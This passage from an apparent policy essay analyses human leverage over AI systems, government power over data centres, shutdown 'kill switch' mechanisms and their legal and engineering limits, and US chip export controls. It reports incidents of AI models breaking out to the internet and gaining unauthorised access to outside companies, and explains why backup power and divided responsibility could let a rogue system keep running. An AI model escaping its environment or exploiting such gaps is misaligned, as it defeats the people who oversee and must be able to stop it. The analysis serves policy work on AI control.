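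Economic growth also affects the lower bound on alignment. In the earlier example, the bound rose from 0.76 to 0.97 as κ grew from 10 to 100. If people's productivity also grew tenfold, they would need only 2% of the resources to be as well off as before, and the bound would stay at 0.76. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far. This is a reasonable guess about the very long run, but over a few decades human needs might shrink faster than AI's demand for resources grows.

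### Would people still be worth paying?

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that, because of comparative advantage, people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. The supply of AI is limited, so it makes sense to use AI where it is most useful and leave other work to people, just as a busy surgeon who types fast may still employ a typist.

Mohseni accepts that people could go on adding something, which keeps θ below 1, but this contribution isn't enough to keep them as well off as before. If people add 5% to AI output, the AI population has no reason to give them more than 5% of the resources, and they may need 20%. Competition among AI systems to hire people could raise human pay to at most the full value of what people add, while competition among people pushes it down.

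Smith himself makes an exception for a world in which energy can be turned directly into more computing power. The supply of AI would then no longer be limited, and using energy to make more AI could be more profitable than using it to feed people. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though a horse could still pull a cart.

Unlike horses, people can vote, own land and cut off an AI system's power, so the comparison overstates how helpless they would be. But this leverage comes from law and from the ability to harm the other side, not from comparative advantage.

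### Would AI that needs nothing from people have a reason to harm them?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion that followed it, Barnett (2024) argues that AI systems would gain less from harming people as doing so became easier. Hunter-gatherers are almost powerless against modern states, so they rarely stand in the way of anyone's goals. Similarly, if people no longer ran the world, AI systems would have little to gain by removing them.

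Barnett also considers a less comforting comparison, to the wild animals that people harm unintentionally by clearing the forests they live in. Barnett thinks people would fare better than these animals because they can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also avoid harming weaker parties because newer systems could one day make them the weaker ones.

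Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if AI systems could get everything they wanted without using human land, energy or materials. But AI systems could make people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for electricity and land. Whether that happens depends on how much AI systems want, which is again the question of whether their goals are insatiable. The hunter-gatherer example offers limited comfort, since modern societies took most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used.

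One commenter objected that if AI systems could seize what people have, a negotiated settlement might amount to extortion, with people paying to avoid an attack. The terms would then get worse for people as an attack became easier for the AI systems. Barnett replied that AI would create so much new wealth that even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AI had never existed.

Mohseni's Proposition 2 shows why this doesn't follow. New wealth guarantees that the two sides have more in total, but bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if bargaining failed. Barnett could still be right if people would lose little from a breakdown, or if AI systems gave some weight to people's welfare. People would then be comfortable for one of those reasons, rather than because of the size of the economy.

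Barnett proposes giving AI systems legal rights so that they would have something to lose by breaking the rules. Mohseni argues that such arrangements last only while AI systems still gain enough from trade with people, or people can still impose large enough losses on them.

### What if AI systems have no goals of their own?

AI may remain a tool that does what its operators want. In that case, there would be no second party with aims of its own, and most of what Goldstein says about war between people and AI would not apply.

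Mohseni's model can still describe this case if the people who control AI take the place of the AI population. θ then measures how well they could do without everyone else, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. A small group with a fully automated economy might need neither workers nor taxpayers. Other people's leverage over this group would depend on whether they could still withhold something from it or otherwise make it worse off.

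People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, if AI systems disrupted the food supply so badly that people couldn't reliably feed themselves, people would have lost control even if the systems had no aims and had won no power. People might still have to switch such systems off, but threatening systems that have no aims would achieve nothing.

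## What power do governments have over data centres once they are built?

American governments demanded more from AI companies in 2025 and 2026, but mostly over data centres that had not been built yet. If Vernon's obsolescing bargain applied, governments would by now be demanding more from the sites already running, such as higher taxes, higher electricity prices or a duty to use less power during shortages. A government does seem to be in the same position as one of Vernon's host states after the mine was dug, because the owner of a finished data centre can't move the building, the substation or the grid connection elsewhere.

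### Who has sunk money into a data centre?

A data centre is easier to move than a mine, because chips make up a large part of its cost and the owner can ship them to another site. Chips also need replacing every few years, so a site stays useful only if somebody keeps investing in it. A state that drove the owner away would soon be left with obsolete equipment, or with an empty building if the owner had taken the equipment away.

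Growth gives governments a further reason for restraint. In Thomas and Worrall's model, a state that expects more investment has more to lose by breaking its word. AI compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, so each year's additions come to 2.3 times everything installed at the start of that year. If a state with a typical share of the industry imposed harsher terms on its existing data centres, it would put at risk more than twice as much computing power as it already had. If building slowed, states would have less to lose, and terms for existing sites could get worse quickly.

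The public also sinks money into data centres. Utilities build power lines and substations for large new customers. PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, commits up to three years ahead to pay power plants to be available. If a data centre opens late or never opens, the more than 67 million people PJM serves still pay for that capacity.

Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, cites a calculation by PJM's independent market monitor of how data centres affect what power plants are paid for being available. In the year starting in mid-2027, these payments will total about $16.4 billion. The monitor estimates that they would be about $6.5 billion lower without existing and expected data centres, a difference of roughly $97 for each person in the region. About $6.2 billion of the difference comes from expected new demand rather than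 data centres already operating. The monitor largely held the supply of power plants fixed, and a price cap and a price floor also affected the result, so data centres alone did not cause the whole increase.

Forecasts of this demand can be badly wrong, partly because a developer may ask several utilities to connect the same project but build it only once. In 2026 PJM planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of extra supply as a backstop. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts quoted by Howland (2026) in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* said the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts.

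So before a data centre opens, electricity customers may be the ones in the mining company's position, because they have paid for equipment that is useful mainly to one party, and that party can still withdraw.

### Taxes and electricity prices

Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and owners benefit again whenever they replace their chips. At a 6% tax rate, the exemption saves an owner $600 million each time it replaces $10 billion worth of chips. A state that repealed the exemption after construction could collect a great deal from existing sites, much as Malaysia did when it raised Exxon's taxes.

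States have been cautious about withdrawing tax exemptions for data centres. Ohio's legislature voted to repeal its exemption in 2025, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal. In the same year Minnesota began taxing the electricity that large data centres use, but it also extended the exemption for their equipment to 35 years. The companies may have gained more from the extension than they lost to the new tax.

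Electricity prices have moved more clearly against the companies. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a rule requiring new data centres served by AEP Ohio, a local utility, to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This solves a hold-up problem, because the company must commit before the utility spends money on its behalf.

In March 2026, large technology companies made the White House a promise known as the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to supply or purchase their own electricity and to cover all the costs of the infrastructure that serves them. Sofi notes that no single institution can enforce the pledge. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the grid operators govern the wholesale system, while the states largely oversee household bills and local distribution. Each can deal with its own part and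 leave the remaining risk with someone else. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's latest order to the grid operator PJM did not address who would pay for network upgrades, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

### Who loses power first in a shortage?

When electricity runs short, a grid operator has to cut off some users. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that PJM, a grid operator, proposed to let new data centres connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to lose power first during shortages. Under the proposals that Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, described that summer, PJM would keep a register of large users and record whether each had brought its own supply. In an emergency, it could require users that had not done so to switch to backup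 generators or use less power.

On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan. It found that PJM's rules for cutting off large users intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision left the matter largely to the states (SEJ summary, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*).

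FERC's ruling limits what PJM may do and does not protect data centres from state governments, but in practice the companies still gain from it. PJM could have applied one rule across the whole region. Now 13 states would each have to write their own, and each may hesitate to be stricter than its neighbours. FERC had also rejected a complaint from the market monitor, who wanted it to establish that PJM could refuse large users. According to RTO Insider, a trade publication, FERC said it was already considering the issues in other cases.

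A reasonable objection to PJM's plan was that a data centre that can be cut off in an emergency still uses power the rest of the time, and may not cut back as readily as its operator promises. The market monitor estimated that large campuses offering this flexibility, but no new power plants, could add as much as $5.48 billion a year to what customers pay for capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flexible Power Use by US Data Centers is Fiction, Report Says* (2025).

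In June 2026 FERC voted unanimously to make all six regional grid operators under its authority justify or rewrite their rules for large users (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load*). The operators replied in November. PJM proposed to study together, in a single one-year review, requests for power and requests to build power plants. Others suggested rules on flexible use, on customers bringing their own capacity and on disclosing costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

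The federal government has a more direct power over sites that are already running. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 gives the energy secretary some temporary control over how the electricity system operates in an emergency (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Power Act*, 2026). On 26 January 2026, during a severe cold spell, the Department of Energy used it to let the grid operator PJM order data centres and other large users to run their backup generators. PJM could do so only as a last resort, during the highest level of grid emergency or just before declaring one. The order lapsed after five days (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) called the approach novel.

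The practice soon became routine. PJM asked for similar powers in May and again in June, when it sought to cover large users' standby generators and batteries, including any not connected to the grid (Department of Energy, 2026). The Department of Energy issued another order on 1 September.

These orders are the closest match to Vernon's theory. The owners had bought generators to protect themselves, and the government then claimed the use of them. But a data centre that PJM moves onto its own generators keeps working, though the owner has to pay for fuel and the neighbours are exposed to diesel fumes.

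Courts can also limit the emergency power. The Trump administration used the same section to stop utilities from closing old coal plants. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, argue that this expanded the president's role in running the grid at the expense of FERC, the expert agency Congress had given the job. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against an order that had kept the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open (Proctor, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Michigan Coal-Fired Plant Operating*). Although that case was about a power station, it shows that an energy secretary who declares an emergency may have to defend the declaration in court.

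Texas has gone further than PJM was allowed to. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires any data centre that seeks a grid connection after the end of that year to install a switch that can cut its power in an emergency. State senators were preparing the bill while OpenAI was courting the governor. The Spokesman-Review reports that two of the lobbyists OpenAI brought to a meeting in Austin were former chiefs of staff to the governor. Texas leaders wanted the data centres and the tax revenue, but the state passed the law anyway, which suggests that a place with enough to offer data centres can impose strict rules on new ones.

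### Where else companies can go

A company that dislikes one state's terms can build in another. By July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the first to cover a whole state. According to her order, the pause would keep New Yorkers from paying for infrastructure built for customers that might never fully materialise. Such a moratorium protects the public from spending money too early, but it gives New York no extra power over existing data centres, and developers can build in Ohio or Texas in the meantime.

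Companies can also generate their own electricity. Elon Musk's xAI powered its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis with mobile gas turbines, and OpenAI's partners Oracle and Crusoe have pursued off-grid sites. Utilities and state regulators have much less leverage over a company that can run without the grid.

An off-grid site still needs permits, fuel and working machines. Lawyers for an environmental group argued that xAI had wrongly treated its turbines as "non-road engines", a category for movable equipment, and so avoided federal air permits. The Environmental Protection Agency later clarified that such turbines must meet the same requirements as stationary power plants, according to TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the gas turbines at a small off-grid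 data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, and the site ran on diesel while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already polluting the air. Residents complained of burning lungs, and a local official called for new laws on generators. The article adds that an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

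Some companies build data centres beside a power plant but keep a grid connection, so regulators still have some power over them. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer customers who supply such sites a choice of transmission services, including options for those able to limit what they draw from the grid. A company that draws less can pay for less transmission service, but FERC still approves the terms.

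Some companies are exploring data centres in orbit. In November 2025 Google announced plans to launch two test satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. These would escape state and local control, because they would run on sunlight rather than a utility's power and would need no building permit from a county. The national government would keep much of its authority, because rockets and radio links need government licences and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

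The main measures differ in which data centres they affect:

| Measure | Data centres affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payments to AEP Ohio | New | Approved in July 2025 |
| Emergency cut-off switch in Texas | New | Became law in 2025 |
| New York's moratorium | New | One year, from mid-2026 |
| PJM's plan to cut some users off first | New | FERC rejected most of it in October 2026 |
| Federal orders on backup generators | Existing | Issued repeatedly in 2026 |
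| Clean-air rules for on-site turbines | Existing and new | xAI lost its exemption |

So far, Vernon's theory fits data centres poorly. Governments have mostly raised the cost of building new ones, when companies can still go elsewhere, and have demanded little more from companies that have already built. This may even help the established companies, because rivals that build now face costs that the established companies avoided.

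Many of these data centres are only a few years old, though, and host states often waited longer than that before reopening a deal. The two measures that affect existing sites also fit the theory quite well, since the owners accepted both without closing down. The industry's growth, competition among US states, and the division of authority between the states and Washington seem to protect existing sites at present, and none of these depends on the companies being able to move what they have built.

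### Six ways to stop an AI system

Ordinary bargaining takes months, and a company that loses usually pays more. In an emergency, officials might need a particular set of computers to stop within hours. Somebody at a data centre's breakers can shut them off in minutes, but a government may need far longer to establish that it has the authority to order this.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examine whether American officials could do it. Colgan is a political scientist who directs the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University. The paper deals with loss of control, meaning that people fail to restrain a general-purpose AI system acting on its own and serious harm may follow. It arranges the possible responses as a ladder, with the least disruptive at the bottom:

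| Step | Action | Who would act | What could stand in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company deploying the system | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect from networks and revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of the system's accounts |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | The developer does not control the machines it runs on |
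| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and building operators | Many private companies must act, under laws that are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the machines are abroad |

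Cutting the power is the last resort because it causes the most disruption and is the least precise option. A large data centre may serve thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the emergency.

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in an emergency where a moderately dangerous system is running on machines that officials can identify. In a catastrophe threatening the whole country, officials might quickly override legal obstacles. If the system did not depend on particular machines, cutting power to one site would achieve little.

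Their example shows how easily responsibility can be divided. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial computer security work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The system starts breaking into other organisations, including hospitals. The developer has a contract with the firm but can't switch off the adapted system. The firm doesn't own the machines, and the owner of the machines doesn't know what the system is doing. Every machine has a human owner, but none of the three parties has both the knowledge and the means to stop the system.

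The example also qualifies the claim by Sastry and colleagues that compute is easy to detect. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so smaller sites can do it, and these are more numerous and harder to find.

### Why a lawful power cut would be slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if a system had to be stopped by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". The rules for the grid exist to keep customers connected and to ration scarce power. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), an account of their paper, explains that these rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away.

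Section 202(c) may not offer a way round this, even though the energy secretary has used it freely. The emergencies named in the department's orders are sudden increases in demand and shortages of electricity or equipment. The orders also mention "other causes", and a government lawyer might argue that this covers a dangerous AI system. But after the Michigan ruling, a utility told to disconnect a major customer on that basis would have good reason to ask a court before complying.

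Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic route if the companies involved don't act voluntarily. A judge could order the data-centre operator to shut down the site, which is the fourth step on the ladder. The operator has access to every source of power in the building, whereas a utility controls only the supply from the grid. The weakness of this route is that it takes time, because officials must first find the right building and persuade a judge that the danger is real.

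None of this shows that a shutdown would fail. Most companies would presumably want to stop a system that was attacking hospitals, and their own engineers could often do so without a government order. The paper examines cases where companies refuse or can't, or where people don't agree quickly enough that the situation is serious. It covers only the United States and is meant as a diagnosis rather than a plan.

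### Backup power

Data centres have batteries that take over at once if the grid fails, and generators that start soon afterwards. Many have enough fuel on site for a day or more. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which this equipment kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The Virginia site whose gas turbines failed in July 2026 similarly ran on diesel.

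In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia, data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own supplies almost simultaneously, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. Grid operators then had to deal with a sudden excess of power. Disconnecting a very large data centre without warning could therefore cause trouble for other customers while the computers inside kept working.

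The emergency switch that Texas requires is useful for its intended purpose of relieving the grid in a shortage, but it would be much less useful for stopping an AI system. The same is true of the federal orders that rely on backup generators, because those generators would make a power cut ineffective.

Governments' aim of protecting households from higher bills conflicts with their aim of keeping control over data centres. To keep bills down, officials want data centres to bring their own power, and the White House pledge commits the largest companies to building it or paying for it. If they build it on site, electricity customers get a better deal, but a utility's ability to cut off the grid supply matters less. Shutting down the site would then depend even more on reaching the people who run it.

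A government may still be able to cut off power to a data centre that generates its own electricity, because a gas turbine usually needs a pipeline and a diesel generator needs fuel deliveries once its tank is empty. But it would also have to find the fuel suppliers and persuade them to stop, and each would want to know what authority the government had to ask.

### Matching the order to the switch

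*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., 2026), by six researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the engineering. It describes possible shutdown mechanisms at each level of an AI system, from the chips and buildings to the software and networks.

At every level, someone has the technical ability to intervene, though this may not be the company that developed or owns the AI. Interventions at the same level can also vary widely in scale. A network company might block one internet address or cut the connections between many. A data-centre operator might disconnect one chip or the whole building.

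The right intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial AI service, the provider may only need to close an account. If an AI agent has left the environment where its operator meant to keep it, several companies might have to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would have to know before giving an order: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to contact them. Officials would also need a way to check that the intervention had worked.

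This work is demanding, but much of it is ordinary preparation. Officials could use PJM's proposed register of large users to find the big sites and identify who runs them, but not to learn which AI systems run there. The register would also miss many of the smaller sites that can run a trained model.

Refineries, chemical plants and other factories have had emergency shutdown systems for decades, which automatically halt a process when they detect a hazardous condition. This is an encouraging sign that similar systems could be engineered for data centres. But a refinery's designers can specify the dangerous pressure or temperature in advance, and operators have no comparable reading to show that an AI system has become dangerous.

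AI companies are building their own ways to detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents involved and withdraw the computing resources those agents use. They are combining these methods because a powerful system that runs across many computers has "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. That would be much faster than going to court, but the company would decide in advance which cases count as severe, and one of its own AI systems would monitor for them.

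### The shutdown bills

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would cover models that cost at least $100 million to train. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow a model down or shut it off, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The company would have to disable or slow down the technical processes the system relied on, rather than use a physical switch, according to the German broadcaster DW.

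One of the sponsors, California Democrat Ted Lieu, has argued for it by citing real incidents. In one, OpenAI's models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. A contractor had given those models internet access by mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

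The bill exempts incidents that occur during red-teaming, the deliberate testing of a model for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's three cases came from security tests, so the bill might not apply to some of the incidents its sponsor cites to justify it, depending on how officials read the exemption. Protecting testing makes sense because companies that feared a shutdown order might test less, but a test that reaches another company's systems is no longer purely internal.

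Other proposals followed, including an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed in September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a Senate bill on the subject, S. 5417. Some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown, while others would only require companies to be able to perform one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI.

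Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, names a department to give the order and penalises a company that disobeys. That should work well if the developer runs its own model in a data centre it controls. But in the example of the rented machines, the developer couldn't comply however large the fine, and the people at the data centre who could might never have heard of the model.

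Fines give a company a reason to obey and prepare, but they can't deter an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. After an escape, the law helps only by getting the right person to act in time.

### Who should hold the power?

A government that could shut down AI systems quickly could also misuse that ability. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that shutdown proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. They wrote after a summer of incidents that alarmed the public. In a poll they cite, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

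A vague definition of an emergency matters more for AI than for a single machine in a factory, because shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and government offices all use would interrupt all of them. Officials could also threaten a shutdown to pressure the company in disputes that have nothing to do with safety. The history of section 202(c) gives some support to this worry, since an administration used a law meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to keep coal plants open. A narrow definition would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would also give lawyers more to argue about while the system was still running.

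Another objection, made in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), is that a mandatory kill switch would itself be a security risk. Anyone who gained control of the switch, such as a hostile government or a criminal group, could shut down services that millions of people depend on. The risk depends on the design. A remote switch covering every major model would be an attractive target. Requiring each data centre to have trained staff who can isolate particular machines, and a telephone number that officials can ring at any hour, would add much less risk because operators can already turn off their own equipment.

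## How long can control of chip supply last?

A government with no authority over a data centre may still be able to stop new chips from reaching it. The United States has been trying to do this to China since 2022, and that case offers the most evidence about how supply control works. It shows how fast a cut-off takes effect and how the target gets round it, but it doesn't show how an AI system with its own goals would respond, because both sides are people.

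### Four years of American controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of all chips above certain performance limits, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed just under the limits. According to American Affairs, the department rewrote its rules a year later to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which met the new limits and ran trained models well. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them too, in April 2025.

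Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, personally lobbied President Trump to lift the restriction. Huang argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none of them, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Sales of the H20 became legal again that July. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to sales of the H200, a much faster chip. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could let up to one million H200s into China. That would be more computing power than Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce in all of 2026.

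After Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H20. The country's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. When the H200 went on sale, Chinese companies had to wait several months to order it and could do so only for certain institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. China had good reason to be wary of relying on American chips, since the United States had just shown that it might withdraw one at short notice.

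The United States tightened its chip export rules again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries, which was generally legal. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will give companies based in China more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s. They also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already renting that much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

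This deadline extends supply control to chips delivered long ago. A foreign operator might be able to ignore American law and keep its chips running, but it will also want next year's chips. Thomas and Worrall's host state keeps its word for the same reason. The threat of withholding future chips will work only as long as the operator expects to need American ones.

In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add three more export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). McGuire thinks the measures are likely to pass by the end of the year (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). One would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, out of China for at least 18 months. Another would ban sales to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines,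 which are older than its EUV machines and which China can still buy.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted from legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it on the assumption that about three-quarters of such cases go undetected. That assumption draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows the true proportion. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling the chips inside China, where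 the trade is legal, by the amounts they seem to sell. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In October 2023 the United States barred sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a newly created Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. McGuire, citing the New York Times, notes that Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Reporting cited by Epoch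 AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Senators questioned Huang about this on 3 December 2026, and he said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. McGuire complains that Huang would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

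A company can dominate the supply of a product and still have little control over where it ends up. Nvidia can refuse a buyer, but it can't easily stop its other buyers from reselling, and Huang says that no company can stop smuggling alone. The estimated amount of smuggled computing power is about what xAI had at the end of 2025, which is enough to matter but far too little to close the gap between China and the United States.

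### China's own chips

Smugglers still depend on Nvidia to design the chips and TSMC to make them. The chokepoint itself weakens if the other side can buy from a rival supplier, do the same work with fewer chips, or download a model someone else has trained. China's government is pushing its companies towards domestic suppliers, the largest of which is Huawei.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its latest model runs at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output would therefore be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

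The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for this year's chips shows how much the company still relies on foreign supplies and workarounds:

| Memory used in Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips |
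|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Processors are less of a problem for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated in 2025 that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year if it devoted all its advanced production to Huawei. Those processors would still need high-bandwidth memory.

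Memory should become easier for Huawei to get. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, China's lack of EUV machines will matter more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist until 2030. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could still be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

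Epoch AI also considers a very optimistic case for China, in which Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but nearly as much as all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2025. So even if China remains far behind, within a few years it could have enough chips of its own to do anything that AI companies could do in 2025.

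### Have the controls been worth it?

Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute, a share that has fallen. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the share at about an eighth when it includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls don't explain the whole gap, because China also spends less. Phenomenal World estimates China's expected AI spending for 2025 at $98 billion, compared with $320 billion for just four American companies.

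Supporters of the controls argue that China can't make enough chips to replace those it can't buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than most analysts expected, and still projected that its output would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027. China is also 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

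The main objection is that the controls create customers for Nvidia's rivals. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI computing at about 90% before the controls and less than 60% by 2025. As more Chinese developers use Huawei's chips, they find faults in its software, which helps Huawei improve it. Huang argues that selling Nvidia's chips to China would slow this down.

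Huawei is short of memory rather than customers, which weakens that argument, and Chinese developers still buy Nvidia's chips when they can. For the next few years, a million H200s would therefore mostly add to China's computing power and replace few Huawei chips, though they might still delay work on Huawei's software. In the longer term, the outcome depends more on the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, which limit how much of its home market Huawei can supply.

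Phenomenal World makes a different objection, based on the powerful and efficient model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. It argues that either the chip ban had worked and DeepSeek had shown that Chinese companies could innovate without American chips, or DeepSeek had obtained banned chips and the ban had failed. This assumes that the controls were meant to stop any Chinese company from building a good model. They may do more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve. DeepSeek also seems to have needed American hardware. When it tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's.

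### Why a cut-off works slowly

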